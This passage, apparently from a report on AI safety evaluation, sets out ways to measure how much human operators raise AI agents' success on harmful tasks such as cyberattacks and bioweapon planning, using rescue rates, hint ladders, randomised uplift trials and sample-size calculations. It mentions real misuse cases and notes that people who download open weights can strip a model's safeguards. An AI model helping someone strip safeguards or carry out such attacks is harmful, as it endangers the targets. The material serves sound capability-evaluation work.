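| Single operations, GPT-5 | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 1.0 | 16.0 seconds |
| Single operations, Qwen2.5-VL | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 1.4 | 20.8 seconds |
| Multi-step tasks, GPT-5 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 seconds |
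| Multi-step tasks, Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 3.9 | 62.4 seconds |

The percentages are consistent with 18 single-operation tasks and 15 multi-step tasks. If so, takeover raised the successes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, from 1 to 10 on the 15 multi-step tasks, too large a change to be due to an extra attempt. On those tasks, GPT-5 was 20 percentage points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL when both worked alone, and less than 7 points ahead when both had an expert. An evaluator who saw only the solo scores would have overestimated how much more people could do with GPT-5 than with Qwen2.5-VL.

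However, the experts may have done much of the work. Across all the software in the benchmark, experts averaged 14.8 seconds on a single operation and 83.1 seconds on a multi-step task when working alone. In the takeover runs, they spent at least 16 seconds on each single operation and 62.4 seconds on each multi-step task with Qwen2.5-VL. The comparison is rough because the VSCode tasks may be longer or shorter than average, but it suggests that the experts could have done the single operations in about the same time without the agent.

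The benchmark's developers had an expert complete each task before accepting it, so such experts working alone would score close to 100%. On the multi-step tasks, the human-agent teams scored 73.3% with GPT-5 and 66.7% with Qwen2.5-VL. The teams beat the agents alone by 47 and 60 points respectively, but both probably did worse than the experts would have done without an agent.

The times in the table also exclude the minutes the experts spent watching. In a separate test with Adobe Illustrator, Qwen2.5-VL took an average of at least 48 minutes on multi-step tasks, with a limit of 55 steps, so each step took at least about 52 seconds on average. If it was as slow in VSCode, an average takeover run of 12.5 steps would have lasted about 11 minutes, and the expert was active for one of them. An operator who watches several agents at once spends less time on each but may miss more. Grunde-McLaughlin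 and colleagues had their participants run three tasks simultaneously in the first browser study, which may partly explain why they missed errors.

Help on request added at most one success in each row, because the agents hardly ever asked. GPT-5 made 0.3 requests per multi-step task and Qwen2.5-VL made 0.2, and neither asked for help on the single operations. This could change with training. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) contains coding and database tasks, each missing three to five pieces of information that an agent discovers it needs only as it works and can get only by asking. It scores agents on the share of gaps they ask about and the share of their questions that are useful, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training on this score improved both shares and the agent's task completion rate. If an agent asked at the right moments, its operator could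 skip most of the watching, so the team could need far less human time to reach a given score even if the agent's solo score stayed the same.

With these records an evaluator can plot success against human time. The invented figures below are for 20 tasks.

| Human time allowed per task | Agent with an operator | People without the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 5% |
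| 30 minutes | 75% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 60% |

The first row is the agent's score without help. The first 5 minutes of help add 20 points, and the last 90 minutes add only 5. Different rows apply to different attackers, since a criminal running dozens of agents can give each one a few minutes, while a well-staffed group with one target can spend hours. The right-hand column shows how much of the success at each level of help people could have achieved without the agent.

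The evaluator has to set the limits on helping time in advance and assign tasks to them at random. In ordinary use, people spend more time helping with runs that are going badly, so runs with more help would tend to succeed less often even if all the help was useful.

Usage logs can show that a person intervened without showing whether the agent needed the help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of the earlier figure on 4–8 hour tasks, reports that over half of the successful ones "involved 1 or more interventions", but not how many needed one or how long the interventions took. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

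If an agent works only on computers, evaluators can test whether an intervention was needed. They save the state of the machine and the agent's memory just before the operator steps in, then let the agent continue from there ten times with the intervention and ten times without. If the agent succeeds seven times with the intervention and twice without, the intervention raised its success rate from that point by about 50 percentage points. If it succeeds seven times either way, the operator fixed something the agent would have fixed itself.

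### Hint ladders

Operators differ in skill and attention, which makes their results hard to reproduce. Evaluators can replace them with a hint ladder, a fixed series of hints from the vaguest to the most explicit, and record how many hints the agent needed to solve each task.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) defines an eight-rung ladder of help for an AI tutor that helps students with programming. The ladder could be adapted to testing agents, and the right-hand column below lists who could give each kind of help.

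| Rung | Help given | Who could give it to an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H0 | Encouragement, with nothing new | Anyone |
| H1 | Restating or clarifying the problem | Anyone who understands the goal |
| H2 | Pointing to the relevant concept | Someone who knows the field |
| H3 | A leading question about the next step | Someone who can see what comes next |
| H4 | A description of the approach, in words | An expert who has worked out the approach |
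| H5 | A worked example of a different problem | An expert who recognises the type of problem |
| H6 | An outline of the solution with key lines missing | Someone who already has the solution |
| H7 | The full solution | Someone who already has the solution |

An agent that can finish most of the tasks it first failed with only H0 or H1 help would be dangerous if a novice used it. The man who attacked Indonesian government sites by urging the model to keep trying was giving H0 help. An agent that needs H4 help depends on an expert, and one that needs H6 or H7 is mostly copying.

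Giving agents hints can also reveal differences between them that don't appear in their solo scores. *BountyBench* (2025) tested eight agents, all from 2025 or earlier, on finding flaws in real software. When the agents had no information about the flaw, the confidence intervals for most of their success rates included zero. When they were given the category of the flaw and the title of the original bug report, all eight had success rates clearly above zero.

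A hint helps only if it gives the agent information it lacks. *AgentCyberRange* gives agents two levels of hint. On web tasks, the first level names the vulnerable pages, which raised the best-of-three success rate by an average of 12 points across the models tested. The second level added only 3 more. On tasks inside a network, the first level provides a map of the network, which added nothing on average, and the second describes specific flaws, which added 13 points. An evaluator who used only first-level hints would have concluded that help was valuable on web tasks and useless inside a network.

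Hints also can't always be ranked by how much they help. In one task from *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent had to choose advertising channels using population data. It scored 0.31 alone, 0.62 when the evaluators gave it the correct data, and 0.85 when they instead told it which type of algorithm to use. But the run that scored 0.85 still ended in a wrong answer, because the agent applied the right algorithm to its own incorrect data. The score was high because it included credit for partial progress. An evaluator who wants a rescue rate should count only correct final results, and should test the hints together as well as separately.

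The timing of hints can follow a rule too. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, gave an agent a hint in one detective game whenever it had gone 100 steps without reaching a new milestone. The agent reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints, and all of them within 758 turns with hints. The rule works the same way every time, but it detects only stalling. It would not trigger a hint when an agent is confidently pursuing a mistake, the error that the GTG-1002 operators had to watch for.

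The people who write the hints usually know the answer. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task that its developers built from a model's real-world attempt, an agent has to produce lamps on a budget. A hint tells it where to buy parts, who can wire them, and what makes a good stand. The model Sol averaged 9.2 lamps per trial with the hint and 1.0 without it. Over three rounds of testing, the hint added 8.5 lamps (95% interval 6.9 to 10.1). An operator who had made lamps before could give this hint, but a novice would have to find out the same things as the agent. A ladder of hints therefore measures how much a piece of knowledge helps, and evaluators need a separate test with real people to find out who has that knowledge.

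Hint ladders need the same control group as rescue rates. If every rung starts a new run, an agent with a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt will solve about 67% of them by the fifth rung, even if the hints are useless.

### Simulated operators

A language model can play the operator, as in *HAS-Bench*, so evaluators can run thousands of assisted attempts. But it is hard to decide what to tell the simulated operator. If it is given the solution, it is a hint ladder with more flexible wording. Otherwise it is a second AI agent, and the test measures how well two agents work together.

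Simulated people also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people, all playing the user on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The models were more cooperative and more alike than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. A simulated operator that describes the task fully would inflate the measured team gain, since real people often leave things out. One that rarely objects would correct fewer of the agent's mistakes, which would lower the measured gain.

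*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who worked with an agent on customer service tasks for a shop. The simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. If the same holds for operators, a simulated operator would understate the team score on the tasks that agents have only begun to attempt. Both studies simulated customers, who want something from the agent and don't supervise it, so the size of the error could be quite different for an operator.

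Evaluators can still use simulations to get a more precise estimate from a small number of human runs. Suppose a simulated operator rescues 50% of 200 failed tasks. People then try 40 of those tasks, chosen at random, and rescue 30%, while the simulator had rescued 45% of the same 40. The simulator was 15 points too high on those 40 tasks, so subtracting 15 points from its 50% gives a better estimate of 35% for the whole set. This works only if the simulator and the people tend to succeed on the same tasks. If they don't, the correction adds more noise than the extra 160 tasks remove, and the 40 human runs alone give a better estimate.

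## Trials that compare people, agents and teams

Rerunning an agent's failed tasks with an operator doesn't show what the operator could have done without the agent, and it shows little about whether the operator would have made the agent fail at tasks it completed alone. A randomised trial can measure both if it includes people working alone, agents working alone and teams of the two.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for such trials in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They argue that current safety tests leave out the person who would misuse the model. Benchmarks test the model by itself, and human raters only judge its outputs. Red-team exercises, in which testers try to get harmful material out of a model, end once the testers succeed and rarely compare the result with what a determined person could do using a search engine.

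They also listed nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size and four gave no figure for the effect. The published figures can also disagree. In Anthropic's trials on planning how to acquire biological weapons, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 times, and a later card gave 1.5 times for the same model.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with their usual tools (H), the AI alone (A), and people with the AI (HA). The AI-alone condition also shows whether a good joint result is just the model's output passed on by a person.

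### Four arms

A trial for capability thresholds needs a little more than this minimum because operators differ in skill and an attacker can spend money on retries instead of a human operator.

| Arm | What it gets | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices with the internet | Search, but no AI | H for novices |
| Agent alone | The same total spending as a team, with retries | A |
| Novices with the agent | The agent, and training in using it | HA for novices |
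| Skilled operators with the agent | The same agent and training | HA for skilled operators |

These arms measure the uplift for novices and the team gain for both kinds of operator. To measure uplift for skilled operators, the trial would need a fifth arm in which skilled people have only the internet. This arm is worth adding if the threshold is about what experts can do with a model.

The agent working alone has to get the same budget as the team, because the operator's time costs money. Suppose an operator earns $25 an hour for 8 hours and uses $50 of computing, so the team costs $250. If a solo run also costs $50, the agent alone should get five runs. Evaluators should also report the agent's score for one run. Comparing the team with one solo run shows what the person adds to a run, while comparing it with five shows whether an attacker would do better to spend the wages on computing.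 For tasks where an attacker couldn't check the result, the agent should have to choose one of its five answers to submit.

All four arms should do the same tasks. Evaluators should write new tasks, because a model may have seen published solutions in training and participants may find them online. Each participant should get a random selection of the tasks in a random order. Evaluators should keep some tasks that the agent failed in every pilot run, since operators may add the most on those.

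### Recruiting and training

"Novice" can mean many things. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, defined it by a minimum and maximum level of expertise in each field (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Their biology participants needed at least one completed college course in a subject such as microbiology, and could be studying for a biology degree but not have finished one. These limits exclude people who would fail with any tools and people who would succeed without the model. A security trial could require novices to know how to use a command line but never to have done paid security work.

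*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends screening participants for experience with AI, which is a separate skill. Without screening, one arm might end up with more people who already use agents every day. Skilled operators should also know the field well, which mattered more than a programming background in the Claude Code sessions.

Participants in both agent arms should then train until they can pass a practice task. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had a four-hour introduction to language models, but a real attacker can practise for weeks. The internet group should train in searching for just as long, so that the effect of extra preparation isn't attributed to the agent.

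Participants also need an incentive to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. Paying participants a bonus for each milestone and a larger one for finishing would discourage them from giving up halfway.

### Time, safeguards and scoring

A single time limit can hide some of the difference between people working with and without an agent. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave people three hours to reproduce a result from a scientific paper. Five of the 25 attempts without an agent ran out of time, but none of the 25 with an agent did, so the average time saved was probably larger than they measured. A trial of dangerous capabilities could record progress after 1, 8 and 40 hours, which would also distinguish an agent that makes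 people faster from one that lets them do something new.

The main trial should run with safeguards off in all three arms that use the agent, so that refusals don't distort the comparison. A smaller group can repeat the tasks with safeguards on, to show what the released product would allow. The evaluators should keep the same model version and scaffold throughout the trial.

It is hard to keep the internet-only group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants may use chatbots after hours. If AI raises task completion from 10% to 25%, and a fifth of the internet-only group secretly uses it, that group's average rises to 13% and the measured difference shrinks from 15 points to 12. Supervised sessions and a search tool without AI summaries would prevent most of this AI use.

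The main score should be completion by any route, because agents often reach an answer without passing the expected milestones. Milestones are still useful as a second score, because in the laboratory trial they showed progress that the completion rates did not.

Written plans need human graders. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, experts graded each step for accuracy and completeness without knowing which group had written the plan. In every field tested, the model sometimes gave instructions rated as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift in only one. Evaluators therefore shouldn't infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers.

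That trial also had a group who planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Comparing each person's two plans reduces the effect of differences between people. But nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so the measured improvement includes whatever an extra day would have added anyway. Adding a group that revised with only the internet would make it possible to separate the two effects.

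### How many people

Suppose novices with the internet complete 10% of tasks, and the trial has to be able to detect a rise to 25% with the agent. If each person attempts one task, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means that an agent with no effect would produce a significant difference 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.0225 = 96.8, so each arm needs 97 people and the three human arms need 291.

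RAND's security trial and the laboratory trial both had fewer than 80 people in each group. A trial with 77 people per group would have about a 70% chance of detecting this difference. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields from biosecurity to education. The median study had 110 participants in total.

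Researchers disagree about how strict the significance test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a 0.5% significance level for new claims, because false positives would set a bad precedent in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the 5% level but raise the power to 95%, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They suggest planning trials to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift.

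| Completion without and with the agent | 5% level, 80% power | 5% level, 95% power | 0.5% level, 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 25% | 97 per arm | 161 | 165 |
| 10% and 50% | 17 | 28 | 29 |
| 1% and 5% | 282 | 467 | 478 |

The last two rows both show a fivefold uplift, but one needs about 17 times as many participants as the other. To choose a trial's size, evaluators therefore need to know roughly how often people succeed without AI, as well as the uplift they want to detect. For a release decision, raising power to 95% seems the better use of extra participants, since the developer can investigate a false alarm further before acting on it.

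Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies need a single unambiguous answer, because the results aren't currently used to make a "go/no-go" decision. That may be true of a pilot study, but capability thresholds do trigger such decisions, as OpenAI's did for Astra.

Testing for team gain takes fewer people than testing for uplift, because evaluators can run the agent alone hundreds of times and measure its score almost exactly. A trial then needs about 85 operators to detect a rise from 40% for the agent alone to 55% with an operator, and only about 21 to detect a rise from 40% to 70%. If the trial had only as many solo runs as operators, it would need about 171 of each to detect the smaller rise.

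Giving each person several tasks also reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on the next. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, five tasks per person give about as much information as 2.3 independent attempts, and the number needed falls from 97 to about 43. More people can't make up for too few tasks, however, because a trial with two tasks measures the operator's effect only on those two.

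### Reporting the result

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the uplift ratio, HA/H, as the main measure, and a second ratio, HA/max(H, A), to show whether the team outperforms both the person and the agent working alone. They also want developers to publish all three scores (H, A and HA) with confidence intervals, so that readers can calculate the team gain. The scores are more useful than either ratio because a ratio doesn't show how many more people would succeed.

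If nobody succeeds without AI, the uplift ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this can happen by chance. If 5% of people can do a task without AI, there is a 60% chance that nobody in a control group of 10 will succeed. With 97 people, the chance is under 1%.

When a result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for a clear statement of what a trial did and didn't have the power to detect. The laboratory trial's completion rates, for example, are consistent with a ratio of up to roughly 2.8. The trial therefore didn't show that the models were useless, but it did make a fivefold uplift on those tasks unlikely.

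### Objections to running trials

These trials can be expensive. If each participant trains and works for 24 hours, at $25 an hour for novices and $100 for skilled operators, wages for 291 people come to about $350,000, before staff and equipment. But a developer could start with 21 skilled operators, for about $50,000 in wages, instead of running every arm at once. If they add little to the agent's solo score, novices probably won't add much either, and the developer could skip the third arm unless it also has to measure uplift.

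Experts are scarce, and most have other work. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers mostly recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations and social media. Nadgir and colleagues used five of themselves as participants. The scarcity is a serious problem for an arm of 97 skilled operators but less so for one of 21. If all 21 come from the developer's own security team, they may get more from the agent than an outside attacker would, so the trial could overstate the threat.

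Evaluators cannot ethically ask people to build a weapon or attack a real company, so they use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that success on a proxy may not predict success on the real task. They suggest rating tasks on features such as the expertise and materials required, then checking whether results on one safe task predict results on a similar one.

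As a minimum for that check, they ask in one place for a proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, and in another for a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. The stricter standard is better for decisions about catastrophic harm. Even a good proxy is only validated against other safe tasks, so applying its results to the dangerous task still takes judgement.

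Security is a related worry, because a detailed report of how novices succeeded could help other novices do the same. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed weren't expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes keep a secure register, where independent reviewers approve each trial's plan before it starts. The public report could then give the scores and sample sizes without the methods that participants used.

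Results also go out of date quickly, as RAND's retest showed within months. But a developer can reuse the score of people without AI for a while, because it doesn't depend on the model, and running a new agent alone on the same tasks takes only computing. Only the arms in which people work with the agent need new participants. The developer can often postpone these too, because if the new agent alone scores higher than the old team did, an attacker can reach at least that score by letting the agent work unaided.

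Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, and running trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. This could eventually save a lot of time, but they list only nine uplift ratios, on different tasks. A formula based on several benchmarks could fit those nine well and still predict a tenth badly. It would also have missed the change from chatbots to agents unless the data included both.

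The last objection is that agents will soon complete every task in the trial, leaving nothing for people to add. Nadgir and colleagues studied such a case, a benchmark that involves rerunning the code behind scientific papers. The best agent scored 100% and several others scored over 97%. They then had five people reproduce results from 20 other papers, with or without OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. The work took 2.11 times as long without the agent.

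People did little of the work in the assisted attempts. In 19 of the 25, the agent needed no help after someone had started it. In the other six, people made suggestions, clarified the task or redirected the agent after a major error. All 25 finished within the time limit, so if the agent would have failed all six without help, its solo completion rate would have been 76% and the team gain 24 points. The gain was probably smaller, because the prompt told the agent to stop and ask after two or three failed attempts at a problem, and it might have solved some by continuing. (The study counted finishing, not correctness, because nobody knew the right answers.)

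A trial can still show a large uplift in speed after the agent's solo score on a benchmark has reached its maximum. It can also show a small gain from working as a team on messier tasks. But if the agent has already passed a capability threshold by itself, a team trial won't change the rating.

### Deciding without a trial

An assessor who has only an agent's solo score can add a safety margin to it. METR's 2024 *autonomy evals guide* included an example protocol with advice on estimating a model's abilities when better elicitation might raise them. METR also measured the effect of elicitation to predict roughly how much later improvements would add. The guide is now mainly of historical interest because the agents of 2024 were far weaker. A margin based on elicitation covers a better scaffold or more computing power, but not necessarily help from a person who steps in during a run.

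The margin an assessor adds for human help should depend on the agent's solo score, because a fixed margin of 15 points would turn 90% into 105%. If the assessor instead assumes that an operator rescues 40% of the tasks the agent fails alone, solo scores of 10%, 40% and 90% become 46%, 64% and 94%. The rescue rate is hard to choose, because the five challenges from the student competition are consistent with anything from about 5% to 85%. For an agent that scores 40% alone, that range gives a team score between 43% and 91%, which could fall on either side of a 50% threshold.

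A small trial in which skilled operators try the tasks an agent failed can be enough to show whether the team would reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the agent scores 40% alone. The team reaches the threshold if operators rescue at least one sixth, or about 17%, of the failed tasks. Suppose the operators try 20 of those tasks, chosen at random. If they rescue none, the 95% upper limit on the rescue rate is about 14%, which puts the team below the threshold. If they rescue 10, the lower limit is about 30%, which puts the team above it. If they rescue one, the upper limit is about 22%, so the result is inconclusive and the assessor would need to test more tasks.

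As with any rescue rate, testers need to give the agent extra attempts alone on those tasks for comparison. Cases where the operator spoils a task the agent would have solved alone matter less here, because an attacker can let the agent try first and step in only if it fails.

A developer can also convert a team gain into months of model progress. On "The Last Ones", the best average rose from 22 of 32 steps in the results AISI published in April 2026 to 28.5 in those it published in July, or about two steps a month. An operator who could have added four steps to the April agent's average would have matched about two months of progress. The developer could then treat a model with a large team gain like one due two months later, and have the safeguards ready by that time. The conversion is rough, because progress isn't steady and scores flatten out near the maximum.

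### A release decision

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes 50% of a set of simulated attacks, and the agent completes 40% alone. The developer runs the four-arm trial and gets these hypothetical results.

| Arm | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Agent alone, one run | 40% |
| Agent alone, with the same money as a team | 46% |
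| Novices with the agent | 45% |
| Skilled operators with the agent | 70% |

The developer would release the model under its existing safeguards if it had only the solo scores, but it has to strengthen them first because a skilled operator takes the same model 20 points past the threshold. The novices' results wouldn't have changed the decision. They scored 40 points higher with the agent than without it, but no higher than an agent given the same money for retries.

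Testing more operators lets the developer be more confident in the result. If 68 of 97 skilled operators succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would be about 60% to 78%, well above the 50% threshold. If 15 of 21 succeeded, it would be about 50% to 86%. The smaller trial would show that operators improve on the agent's 40%, but would only just show that they pass the threshold.

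The developer also has to check whether the 50% threshold applies to the agent alone or to an attacker using it. If the developer set 50% for solo scores because it expected skilled attackers to reach about 80% with such an agent, the threshold already allows for their help, and comparing the team's 70% with it would count that help twice. In that case, the model is below the threshold on both measures, since the team's 70% is less than 80%. If the threshold applies to what an attacker can achieve with the model, the 70% is the right figure to compare with it.

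Suppose it is, and suppose the developer then repeats the skilled arm with stronger safeguards and the score falls from 70% to 35%. It could release the model as an online service with those safeguards, but it couldn't rely on the 35% if it published the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could try to remove the safeguards. The 70% would then be the relevant score again.
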